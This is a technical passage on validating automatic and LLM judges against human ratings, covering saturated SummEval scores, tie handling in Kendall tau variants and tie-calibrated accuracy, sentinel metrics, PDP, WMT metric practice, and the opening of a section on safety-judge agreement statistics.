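η² = Σ n_s(x̄_s − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here n_s is the number of outputs from a system, x̄_s is that system's average rating and x̄ is the average of all the ratings. In the earlier example with twelve summaries, systems A, B and C had average human ratings of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.0, and the overall average was 3.83. The numerator is 4 × (0.67² + 0.17² + 0.83²) = 4.67, and the denominator, the sum of the twelve ratings' squared distances from the overall average, is 9.67. So η² is 0.48, which means that differences between systems account for about half the variation in the ratings.

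η² is above zero even for ratings unrelated to the systems, because the systems' averages differ by chance. With k systems and n outputs, random ratings give an average η² of (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.18 in the small example and 0.009 in SummEval. To estimate how far chance alone could raise η², Narayanan also shuffled the ratings among the groups 2,000 times and recalculated it each time.

η² ranges from 0.18 for relevance to 0.34 for consistency among the SummEval experts, far above chance, but only from 0.006 to 0.012 among the crowdworkers, which is no better than shuffled data. A researcher could not use the crowdworkers' ratings to rank the 16 systems, and a judge that ranked the systems correctly would not score higher against those ratings for doing so. Checking for top ratings might not have revealed this problem. In the five examples that Fabbri and colleagues print, every crowdworker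 average is between 2.8 and 4.4.

A high η² can also mislead if a few bad systems produce it. Fabbri and colleagues list average consistency ratings for 17 systems. Two of them, Improve-abs (3.27) and a version of GPT-2 without task-specific training (3.40), are far below the rest, which range from 4.25 to 4.99. Those two account for 78% of the squared spread between the systems' averages. Anyone who wants a judge to choose among strong systems should recalculate η² without the weakest ones.

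### Whether lenient judges gain from saturation

Narsupalli and colleagues tested ReFeR, a method in which three small models score a text and a larger one, GPT-4o-mini, receives their scores and gives the final rating. They put their SummEval results in an appendix, arguing that the skewed ratings make the dataset a poor test. They suggest that small models such as Gemma-2-9B give high scores to nearly everything, which resembles the human ratings and so raises their correlation. Larger models, they suggest, follow the instructions more strictly and vary their scores, which lowers their correlation.

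If that were the main effect, Gemma's advantage should be largest for consistency and fluency, where the human ratings are most saturated. The paper's results provide little support for this. Each cell below shows the Spearman correlation, then Kendall's. ReFeR Lite uses one response from the larger model, and ReFeR Turbo averages 20.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
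| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.30 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| ReFeR Lite | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| ReFeR Turbo | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.40 |

Gemma's Spearman correlation is higher than ReFeR Lite's by 0.08 for coherence, 0.05 for relevance and only 0.03 for fluency, and it is no higher for consistency. Gemma seems to judge coherence well, which leniency doesn't explain. The other two small models trail ReFeR Lite on all four qualities but come closest on consistency, which weakly supports the argument. However, ReFeR's final scores draw on the three small models' scores, so this isn't a comparison of independent judges.

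The reasoning is also flawed because scoring everything high does not produce a high correlation. A lenient judge still needs to put its few low scores in the right places. Leniency can help on measures of how close a judge's scores are to the human ratings. It helped Mistral on these measures, even though Mistral's correlation was the worst of the six.

A different version of the argument is stronger. As the example with ninety 5s showed, making fine distinctions among tied outputs lowers a judge's correlation, whether or not the judge is lenient. ReFeR Turbo's averages contain finer distinctions than ReFeR Lite's single responses. Turbo has the higher Spearman correlation on every quality, but its Kendall correlation for consistency is lower (0.39 against 0.42). Narsupalli and colleagues attribute low Kendall values to tied scores, but this comparison suggests that Turbo's was lower because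 it had fewer ties.

Results from Calderon and colleagues also suggest that matching the experts' rating habits can raise a correlation. When they added four rated examples to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's Pearson correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.60 and its closeness from 0.53 to 0.79. The examples moved the models' scores closer to the experts' skewed distribution, but they may also have clarified the task, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

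### Two panels that disagree

The judge's scores match those of SummEval's experts much better than those of its crowdworkers, but careless rating does not explain the difference. Narayanan found that one crowdworker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The reliability of a panel's average, meaning the share of its variation expected to recur with a similar panel, is about 0.83 on each quality for the crowdworkers and ranges from 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. Anyone who checked only whether the raters agreed would have accepted both panels.

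A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and Narayanan also tested five smaller versions. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Fabbri and colleagues had already reported a correlation close to zero between the two panels.

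Part of the experts' reliability comes from the way they worked. After their first round, their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. In a second round, which the crowdworkers did not have, the experts could see one another's scores and reconsidered large disagreements, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

It is not known what the crowdworkers were responding to. Their ratings depend somewhat on the article, with an η² of 0.11 to 0.16 when the summaries are grouped by article, compared with 0.06 by chance. Narayanan found almost no relationship between the ratings and summary length. The crowdworkers' overall scores correlate with the experts' at only 0.07, so they were not simply giving each summary one overall grade that matched the experts' view.

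If 83% of the variation in the crowd averages is stable, and the article and the system together explain at most 17%, then about two-thirds of the variation reflects something that the crowdworkers agreed on about individual summaries and the experts did not see. One possible explanation is that someone attached the crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article. The crowdworkers would then still agree with one another, and the ratings would still vary by article but not by system. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither paper reports such an error. Narayanan confirmed that the data file reproduces the published alpha for the crowd, but that check would not detect this kind of error.

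### Why the most saturated ratings can be the most reliable

Saturation does not always lower a correlation. Consistency has the most top ratings of the four qualities, yet it has the most reliable expert ratings and the highest correlation with the largest judge. The average ratings in the table come from the 17 systems that Fabbri and colleagues list. The other figures are Narayanan's.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
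|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert rating | 3.45 | 4.67 | 4.68 | 3.81 |
| Reliability of a single expert | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| η² by system, experts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pearson correlation, largest judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Neither paper explains the pattern, so what follows is inference. The most likely reason is that the low consistency ratings are very low. Consistency and fluency have almost the same average rating, but more summaries have perfect scores for consistency. The imperfect summaries must therefore have lost more points for consistency, about 1.8 each, compared with a little over one for fluency. Similarly, 7% of summaries have a majority score of 2, and almost none have a 4. The experts appear to have treated consistency as nearly a yes-or-no question.

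Pearson's correlation depends heavily on how far the lower ratings fall below the top of the scale. In the earlier example, ninety 5s and ten 4s had a standard deviation of 0.30. The majority scores for consistency have a nearly identical share of 5s, but their standard deviation is 0.96 because the lower scores fall further below 5. A judge that recognises serious factual errors therefore gets a lot of credit, and experts who recognise the same errors appear highly reliable.

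Rank correlations limit the effect of how far apart ratings are, and when they are used, consistency no longer has the highest correlation. Averaged over the seven judging methods that Narsupalli and colleagues tested, the Spearman correlation is 0.48 for coherence, 0.46 for relevance, 0.44 for consistency and 0.34 for fluency. Consistency also no longer leads in the experts' agreement with one another. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation Metrics* that Kendall correlations between pairs of experts are 0.68 to 0.79 for consistency, 0.69 to 0.81 for coherence and 0.72 to 0.79 for relevance. These studies used different judges or a slightly different version of the dataset, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

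The second round of rating may have helped too. An expert had to review any score more than two points away from a colleague's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. The rule would apply if one expert overlooked a factual error and gave a 5 while the others gave a 2, but not if they differed over relevance by a single point, such as 4 against 3.

Serious errors raise a judge's correlation with human ratings only if the judge can find them. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, a weak judge, had a correlation of 0.06 for consistency, its lowest for any quality, and 0.29 for relevance.

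### Ratings in other datasets

Saturation at the top is common but not universal. In *OpinSummEval* (2023), a dataset of review summaries, most ratings are 3 or 4 on all four qualities. These ratings leave room for better summaries to score higher, but they can still produce many ties. If 3 and 4 each made up 40% of the ratings, 32% of pairs would tie at 3 or 4.

AGIQA-1K, a set of 1,080 AI-generated images, has average ratings that cluster between 3 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Narsupalli and colleagues therefore selected 500 images whose ratings were spread more evenly. This makes it easier to tell good judges from bad ones, but it also widens the range of quality, so the correlations are probably higher than a random sample of images would give. In SEAHORSE, another summarisation benchmark, the range was widened when the summaries were generated. Dai and colleagues note that it includes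 summaries from models trained for only 250 steps.

Agreement figures can reveal saturation, as a small check in *Social Story Frames* (2025) shows. Two people rated short summaries of the purpose of online forums from 1 to 5. On relevance they gave the same rating 90% of the time, yet one chance-corrected coefficient was 0.00 while two others were 0.85 and 0.94. Cohen's kappa is zero when one rater gives every item the same rating, so one of the two people may have done that here. Counts of how often each person used each rating would show whether this happened.

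Many datasets don't include enough detail for a full inspection. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate judges and found that only SummEval allows a comparison of two panels on single outputs. In DICES, a set of safety ratings, all the responses come from one model, so η² by system can't be calculated. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 keep only the three most similar of up to five ratings, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were. One widely available copy of SummEval contains only a single averaged score for each summary. A researcher with that copy can still count perfect averages and tied pairs, but can't tell whether the experts agreed on a summary or their disagreements averaged out.

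## Scoring agreement when human ratings are often tied

When human raters often give both outputs in a pair the same rating, a researcher has to decide how to score a judge on those pairs. The researcher can reward the judge for giving both outputs the same score, penalize it for giving them different scores, or leave the pairs out. Versions of Kendall's coefficient differ mainly in how they treat ties, and the choice of version can move a judge from first place to fifteenth.

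### Five counts

Every pair of outputs belongs to one of five groups: concordant (C), discordant (D), tied only in the human scores (T_human), tied only in the judge's scores (T_judge), or tied in both (T_both). The five counts add up to P, the total number of pairs, and the tau-b formula uses all of them except T_both. Deutsch and colleagues list the versions of Kendall's tau that WMT has used over the years and add a statistic of their own, tie-aware accuracy (acc_eq).

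| Statistic | Formula | Years in use at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a (plain tau) | (C − D) / P | none |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_human)(C + D + T_judge)) | 2021–2022 |
| 2010 variant | (C − D − T_judge) / (C + D + T_judge) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| 2013 variant | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 |
| 2014 variant | (C − D) / (C + D + T_judge) | 2014–2016 |
| acc_eq | (C + T_both) / P | from 2023, with tie calibration |

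The 2010, 2013 and 2014 variants all ignore pairs that people tied. They differ in how they treat pairs that people rated differently but the judge tied. The 2010 variant counts such a pair as an error, the 2013 variant (which is the same as Goodman and Kruskal's gamma) leaves it out, and the 2014 variant scores it halfway between right and wrong.

Adding 1 to the 2010 variant and halving the result gives the share of pairs the judge orders correctly, among pairs that humans rated differently. Doing the same to the 2014 variant gives that share plus half credit for each of those pairs that the judge tied, which is the score expected if the judge's ties were broken at random.

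Only acc_eq has T_both in its numerator. It is the share of all pairs on which the judge's verdict ("first is better", "second is better" or "equal") matches the human ratings.

### Six outputs worked by hand

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six outputs that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces every tie but swaps the last two outputs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which matches the human order wherever people gave different scores but separates the four outputs they scored equally.

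Six outputs form 15 pairs. The four outputs that people scored zero form six tied pairs, and people gave different scores to the outputs in the other nine. The swapping metric has C = 8, D = 1 and T_both = 6. The spreading metric has C = 9, D = 0 and T_human = 6. The table also includes an exact copy of the human scores and a judge that gives every output the same score.

| Metric | Tau-a | Tau-b | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 | acc_eq |
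|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Spreading | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Exact copy | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.00 | undefined | −1.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The swapping metric disagrees with the human ratings on one pair and the spreading metric disagrees on six, but tau-b is almost the same for both. Tau-a and the three WMT variants give the spreading metric the same value as an exact copy of the human ratings. This is a flaw only if the human ties can be trusted, and Deutsch and colleagues believe that ties in MQM ratings can be.

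### A ranking that depends on the formula

In the WMT 2022 data, when two translations share a source text, their human scores are tied in 53% of English–German pairs, 42% of Chinese–English pairs and 44% of English–Russian pairs. Most of these ties are between two error-free translations, and such pairs make up 40% of all English–German pairs. When pairs can also include translations of different source texts, the English–German figure falls to 34%, probably because an easy sentence tends to produce many perfect translations. Dividing each error score by the length of the translation breaks few ties, since scores of zero stay zero, and lowers the English–Russian share only from 44% to 37%.

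The metrics vary far more in how often they tie. Metric-X and COMET-22 are neural networks trained to predict human scores as decimals, and they almost never tie. GEMBA-GPT-4 is an AI judge that prompts GPT-4 for a score, and MaTESe marks errors and adds up their weights. Both tie about 70% of English–German pairs. The table shows the metrics' results for English–German and their ranks among 18 entries.

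| Metric | Pairs it ties | Tau-b | 2010 variant | Calibrated acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| Constant judge | 100% | 0, by convention (17th) | −1.000 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

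Under the 2010 variant, a tie can only lower a metric's result. When Deutsch and colleagues broke MaTESe's ties at random, MaTESe's coefficient rose from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random tie-breaking adds no information about quality. Doing the same for COMET-22 raised COMET-22's coefficient by about 0.005, because it had few ties to break.

GEMBA-GPT-4's first place under tau-b is partly justified. On the 2013 variant of tau, which counts only pairs that both the metric and the human raters separated, it scored 0.487 and Metric-X scored 0.385. GEMBA-GPT-4 therefore ordered roughly 74% of such pairs correctly, and Metric-X 69%. But GEMBA-GPT-4 separated fewer than a third of all pairs, and those were probably the easier ones.

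### How hard texts drop out of the average

Tau-b is undefined for a source text if all its human ratings are tied or if a metric gives all its outputs the same score. Researchers usually leave such texts out when they average tau-b over texts. A text whose human ratings are all tied is left out for every metric, while one that is undefined only because of a metric's tied scores is left out of that metric's average alone.

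Suppose a judge's tau-b on four texts is 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5, which averages 0.20. If the judge had instead given all translations of the third text the same score, and done likewise for the fourth, both texts would drop out and the average would triple to 0.60. The judge would get a better result by not distinguishing between translations of the texts on which it did worst.

Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They sorted Metric-X's decimal scores into a few equal-width bands and replaced each score with its band number. Translations with similar scores then tied, tau-b became undefined for many texts, and the average over the remaining texts rose substantially.

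This can happen without anyone cheating. MaTESe ranks above Metric-X on English–German when its tau-b is averaged over 773 source texts and Metric-X's over 1,133. On the 773 texts that count for MaTESe, Metric-X ranks higher, with a tau-b of 0.296 to MaTESe's 0.281. An AI judge that moves from a 100-point to a 5-point scale could gain in the same way.

When a judge gives every translation of a text the same score, its coefficient for that text is undefined. Counting the coefficient as zero prevents a judge from excluding texts this way, but it penalises the judge for tying translations that people also tied. It is better to compare two judges on the texts where both have a defined coefficient, although this leaves out texts on which either judge made no distinctions. The formula for acc_eq never divides by zero, so it includes every text.

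### Tie calibration

A metric that produces decimals almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, so acc_eq counts nearly every human tie as its mistake. To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues look for a threshold, written ε, and treat any two scores that differ by ε or less as tied. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with ε = 0 and count C, D, T_human, T_judge and T_both.
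2. List all pairs in order of the difference between the metric's two scores, smallest first.
3. Go down the list and turn each pair into a tie. It joins T_both if people tied it too and T_judge if they did not. Recalculate acc_eq after each distinct difference.
4. Keep the ε that gave the highest acc_eq.

When the comparison stays within source texts, the list includes only pairs from the same text, but one threshold applies to every pair. Large datasets can produce hundreds of millions of pairs, but in tests by Deutsch and colleagues, a random tenth of the pairs gave almost exactly the same answer as the full set.

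Here is the search for the spreading metric, which scored the six outputs from 0 to 5.

| ε | Correct ties | Correct orderings | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 |

The best result is 0.67, well below the swapping metric's 0.93, which calibration can't improve. Widening the threshold helps as long as the new ties match human ties more often than they replace correct orderings.

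Calibrated accuracy therefore depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. For the 100 summaries with ninety 5s and ten 4s, two judges could rank the summaries in exactly the same order, with every 4 below every 5, and still differ in acc_eq. If the first judge's scores are evenly spaced from 1 to 100, its best threshold is about 80 and its acc_eq is only 0.84. If the second scores the 5s between 4.5 and 5.0 and the 4s between 3.0 and 3.4, a threshold of 0.5 gets every pair right and its acc_eq is 1.00.

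Treating scores within a threshold of each other as ties doesn't sort outputs into separate groups. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1, the first output ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third do not tie. In the WMT data, most of the ties that calibration added for Metric-X were between high-scoring translations, where the human ties also are. As a possible extension, Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding a cut-off for "perfect" and then calibrating the remaining pairs.

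### The tie rate sets the floor

A constant judge gives every translation the same score, so it ties every pair and its acc_eq equals the share of pairs that people tied. For English–German in 2022, that share was 0.534. Before calibration, the constant judge ranked fourth of 18, and Metric-X ranked eleventh with 0.325. Calibration raised Metric-X to first place with 0.605, only 0.071 above the constant judge.

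No metric should fall below this floor after calibration on the test data, because a wide enough threshold turns any metric into a constant judge. Calibration can therefore hide poor ordering. The metric REUSE has a tau-b of −0.074 on English–German, so it orders translations slightly worse than chance, but its calibrated acc_eq is 0.534, the same as the constant judge's.

Scores from datasets with different tie rates are not comparable. Metric-X has a calibrated acc_eq of 0.605 on English–German and 0.606 on English–Russian, but the constant judge gets 0.534 on one and 0.444 on the other. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain over the constant judge by the largest gain possible:

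(acc_eq − tie rate) / (1 − tie rate)

This gives 0.15 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Russian, so Metric-X added about twice as much on English–Russian. Deutsch and colleagues did not propose this adjustment, but anyone who knows the tie rate can apply it to a published figure.

The floor is much higher in the example with 100 summaries, where the constant judge gets 0.82. Before calibration, the judge that makes no ordering errors gets only 0.18.

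Deutsch and colleagues suggest scoring ties and orderings separately. Tie recall is the share of human ties that the judge reproduces, T_both / (T_both + T_human), and tie precision is the share of the judge's ties that are also human ties, T_both / (T_both + T_judge). Correct-rank recall is the share of human-separated pairs that the judge orders correctly, C / (C + D + T_judge). The constant judge has a tie recall of 1.00 and a correct-rank recall of 0, and the perfectly ordering judge has the reverse. On English–German, COMET-22 was better at recognising ties than at ordering the other pairs at nearly every threshold, so its overall accuracy overstates its ability to tell which translation is better.

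### A threshold fits one tie rate

The best threshold for a metric can vary between datasets, so a user can't rely on a fixed one to decide which differences are unimportant. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, another trained neural metric, by choosing a threshold on data from the 2021 or 2022 contest and applying it to the other year. On English–German, the best threshold differed by only 0.03 between the two years, and using the other year's threshold changed acc_eq by about 2% of its value. On Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer. People had tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and predicting a tie almost never helped in 2021.

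The share of pairs that people tie can determine whether treating small differences in a metric's scores as ties raises or lowers its accuracy. As a hypothetical example, take the pairs that a metric separates by about 0.1. Suppose people tied 30% of them, and the metric orders 45% correctly and 25% incorrectly. Treating these pairs as ties would lower the metric's accuracy on them from 45% to 30%. In a batch of better translations, people might tie 50% of such pairs, and the same metric might order 30% correctly. Treating those pairs as ties would raise its accuracy from 30% to 50%.

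Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers should find each metric's threshold on the test data and use it only to compare metrics fairly. A developer who wants a threshold for everyday use needs human labels for outputs like those the judge will score, and new labels when the outputs improve.

### Whether calibration favours fine-grained scores

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object that calibration on the test data is unfair to metrics with coarse scores. Calibration can give a metric with decimal scores as many or as few ties as fit the data, but a metric with whole-number error scores already has ties, and calibration can only add more.

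Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to each score from MaTESe and from GEMBA-MQM, an AI judge that uses GPT-4 to mark errors. The noise was too small to change the order of scores that differed, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair test should rate the noisy copy of a metric no higher than the original. They then removed tied or untied pairs from the WMT 2023 Chinese–English data to create 13 versions with different tie rates, and calibrated every metric on each version.

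When human ties were rare, the noisy copies scored much higher than the originals. With no human ties at all, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original second to last. The best threshold for both original metrics stayed at zero until human ties reached 39% of pairs, while the best thresholds for metrics with decimal scores changed throughout the range of tie rates. As ties became more common, the scores of the noisy copies and the originals converged. WMT test sets have tie rates between 15% and 53%, so the problem affects real contests.

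Adding noise to a judge's scores, which puts its tied pairs in random order, can raise its measured agreement with people and can hardly lower it. Let t be the share of the judge's tied pairs that people also tied. If left as ties, the judge's tied pairs earn an average credit of t. In random order, they earn credit for about half of the pairs that people separated, or (1 − t)/2. Random order therefore scores higher whenever t is less than one third. If t is higher, calibration can choose a threshold just wider than the noise and restore the original ties, so the noisy copy loses almost nothing.

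The same applies to a judge that could report either whole digits or probability-weighted averages. The averages may score higher after calibration even if the extra detail is meaningless. A researcher can check this by adding a little noise to the whole digits and calibrating again. Any gain shows how much the whole-digit format was lowering the judge's score.

Perrella and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on separate data, but they found that this isn't fully fair either. They calibrated on a fifth of the data, changed the tie rate in that fifth and measured acc_eq on the rest. The ranking of metrics shifted with the tie rate, and the decimal metrics did worse when the two parts had very different tie rates. They still prefer separate data because the tie rates will at least not be identical, but they acknowledge that they have no clearly fair procedure. In the longer term, they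 suggest studying what score differences mean for each metric and fixing the range that counts as a tie in advance.

### Metrics that lack essential information

The noisy copies are examples of what Perrella and colleagues call sentinel metrics, which are built to expose faults in a meta-evaluation. Others in the same study are neural networks trained to predict human scores from incomplete information. One receives only the source text, without the translation it is scoring. Another receives only the translation, so it can measure fluency but not whether the meaning is right.

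The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores on Chinese–English in 2023, first over all translations pooled and then averaged within source texts.

| Metric | Pooled | Within source texts |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained neural metric) | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |

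The source-only sentinel has a higher pooled correlation than GEMBA-MQM because some source texts are harder to translate than others, and long sentences tend to contain more errors. It gives every translation of the same source text the same score, so it cannot rank them. GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on human scores, shares first place in the within-source ranking.

XCOMET-Ensemble may rely on similar shortcuts. Its scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's (0.750) than with people's (0.650). It almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of those perfect or nearly perfect. Perrella and colleagues note that the two networks have similar designs and largely the same training data, which would raise their correlation in any case.

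A source-only sentinel gives every translation of the same source text the same score, so its acc_eq within each source text equals the share of pairs that people tied. It scored 0.240 on the Chinese–English data, where people tied 24% of the pairs, and 0.429 on the 2024 English–German data. BLEU's calibrated acc_eq on the English–German data was 0.431, which is little evidence of skill because it is only 0.002 above the score for calling every pair a tie.

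### Correlating differences instead of counting pairs

A translation that is slightly better than another and one that is far better count the same in acc_eq. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a statistic that takes the size of the difference into account, Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP. For every two translations of the same source text, it uses the difference between their human scores, Δh, and the difference between their metric scores, Δm. PDP is the Pearson correlation between these differences, pooled over all source texts. Each pair enters in both orders, so the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to

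PDP = Σ ΔhΔm / √(Σ Δh² · Σ Δm²)

If every source text has the same number of translations, subtracting each text's average from both sets of scores and computing an ordinary Pearson correlation gives the same result.

A pair that people rated equally has Δh = 0 and adds nothing to the numerator. The metric's own difference still enters the denominator, so a larger difference on a tied pair lowers PDP more. No threshold is necessary. If a metric gives all translations of each text the same score, Dilanni and Deutsch set its PDP to zero, so the floor doesn't depend on the tie rate.

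A test of PDP on English–German data from WMT 2024 included 26 metrics. The translation-only sentinel ranked 16th by PDP and sixth by acc_eq. Both sentinels that give one score per source text came last with a PDP of 0, but they ranked 13th and 15th by pooled Pearson correlation. On the English–German data from 2023, repeat human annotations ranked above every metric by PDP.

To find out why the rankings differ, Dilanni and Deutsch built an imaginary metric for each MQM error category that detects every error in that category and no others. Across categories, these metrics' PDP scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average weight of an error and 0.40 with the number of errors. For acc_eq, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.66. A metric that detects many minor wording errors can therefore score well on acc_eq while missing the rarer errors that change the meaning.

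This supports PDP only if one agrees that severe errors should count for more. Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge that no one knows the true ranking of the metrics, and that they assume a fluency-only sentinel belongs well below the best ones. On the six outputs from earlier, PDP ranks the two metrics in the opposite order from acc_eq. The swapping metric gets 0.71 and the spreading metric 0.83, because mixing up the outputs scored 1 and 2 lowers PDP more than making small distinctions among the zeros.

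PDP's main weakness, which it shares with Pearson's correlation, is its sensitivity to outliers. When Dilanni and Deutsch changed a single score to an extreme value, PDP and pooled Pearson changed more than acc_eq. Both changed less than acc_eq when the researchers added random noise to all the human scores and used the result as a metric.

Consider an invented example with 101 source texts and two translations of each. For 100 of the texts, the human scores differ by 1 and so do the metric's, but the metric ranks the two translations correctly only half the time. For the last text, one translation is garbled and has an error score of 25 while the other has 0, and the metric gives the same two scores. PDP is 625 / 725, or 0.86, even though the metric does no better than chance on the other 100 texts. Its acc_eq is 0.50. Limiting every difference to 5 points, a form of the score clipping that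 Dilanni and Deutsch suggest for outliers, lowers PDP to 0.20.

### What WMT uses now

The organisers of the 2023 contest combined calibrated acc_eq with Pearson correlations and a measure of correctly ordered pairs of systems. The next year, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues dropped Pearson and kept calibrated acc_eq for single translations (*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, 2024). For whole systems they adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how certain each ranking is.

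For each pair of systems, soft pairwise accuracy computes two p-values for the claim that one system is better than the other, one from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. The credit for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores give 0.02 and the metric's give 0.05, the credit is 0.97. If the metric's give 0.40 instead, the credit falls to 0.62, even though the metric still ranks the two systems in the same order as the human scores.

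Lavie and colleagues used the same two statistics in 2025. GPT-4.1, prompted for a score without special training, had the best system-level result (0.849). On single translations it scored 0.489, behind chrF (0.554), which only compares character strings with a reference translation. The researchers call the strength of such simple metrics surprising and mention the difficult source texts, longer passages and wider range of languages as possible causes.

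Tie handling may be another cause. The source-only sentinel scored 0.193 on average, which suggests that people tied about 19% of pairs. When people tie so few pairs, a judge that often gives equal scores will lose credit on many of its ties, as in the experiment by Perrella and colleagues. If the general-purpose models tied as many pairs as GEMBA-GPT-4 did in 2022, part of their deficit comes from coarse scores rather than poor judgement. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.176, below the sentinel. A calibration that tried every threshold would have prevented that, so the 0.176 figure needs checking before anyone interprets it.

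In 2026, PDP replaced acc_eq. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, lists the official statistics as "screen-based" PDP for single translations and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. According to WMT, annotators saw three translations at a time that year, so "screen-based" probably means that only translations shown together are paired.

WMT expected skewed labels in its new task of detecting error-free passages, so it chose the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation computed on two sets of yes-or-no labels. It also included a constant judge that labels every passage as faulty. Tau-b is still in use. In 2026, the *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, uses it for single translations.

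### Choosing a statistic

A developer who wants a judge to pick the best of several drafts can ignore human ties, since either of two equally good drafts will do. The 2014 variant suits this purpose because it leaves out pairs that humans tied and treats the judge's own ties as if they were broken at random, which is how a program would have to break them. Pooling the pairs from all inputs before applying the formula avoids dropping inputs whose own coefficients are undefined. Tie-aware accuracy would penalise the judge for ranking one of two tied drafts above the other, which does no harm here.

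If the judge has to decide whether a new version is better, worse or about the same, it has to predict ties, so acc_eq is the right measure. The developer should set the tie threshold on separate labels with a similar tie rate, because there will be no human labels to calibrate on once the judge is in use. The developer should also report tie precision, correct-rank recall and the constant judge's score alongside acc_eq.

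In a published comparison of many judges, calibrated acc_eq is easy to interpret as long as the tie rate appears next to it. It is least reliable, and the noise check is most useful, when human ties are rare and some judges use coarse scales. Tau-b is acceptable if every judge's average covers the same texts.

PDP is a better choice when one serious error matters more than several small ones, as in medical or legal translation. It needs to be calculated a second time with large differences capped, to show whether a few garbled outputs produced the result. PDP also assumes that raters spread their scores to a similar degree. If they don't, a rater who uses the whole scale will influence it more than one who stays near the top.

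Within-source statistics don't measure how well a judge works as a filter that has to accept or reject outputs for different inputs. Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing only translations of the same text, and they acknowledge that this leaves the gap. A correlation pooled across inputs does cover this use, but a judge can score well on it by recognising difficult inputs. Comparing the judge's correlation with that of a sentinel that is given only the input shows how much of it comes from reading the output.

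## Checking safety judges when unsafe cases are rare

Most safety judges are filters that label each response safe or unsafe, and the number of unsafe responses they let through matters most. Unsafe responses are usually a small share of a labelled sample, so a judge can miss every one of them and still match nearly all the human labels. Researchers often use chance-corrected statistics for this reason, but two of the three common ones are no better than raw agreement at revealing missed cases.

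### Kappa, PABAK and AC1

All three statistics start from the observed agreement, P_o, which is the share of items that the judge and the human label identically. Cohen's kappa then corrects for P_e, the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the product of the two raters' shares of "unsafe" labels plus the product of their shares of "safe" labels. If each rater labels 3% of items unsafe, P_e is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Researchers use the same formula for pairwise preferences, where ties complicate it.

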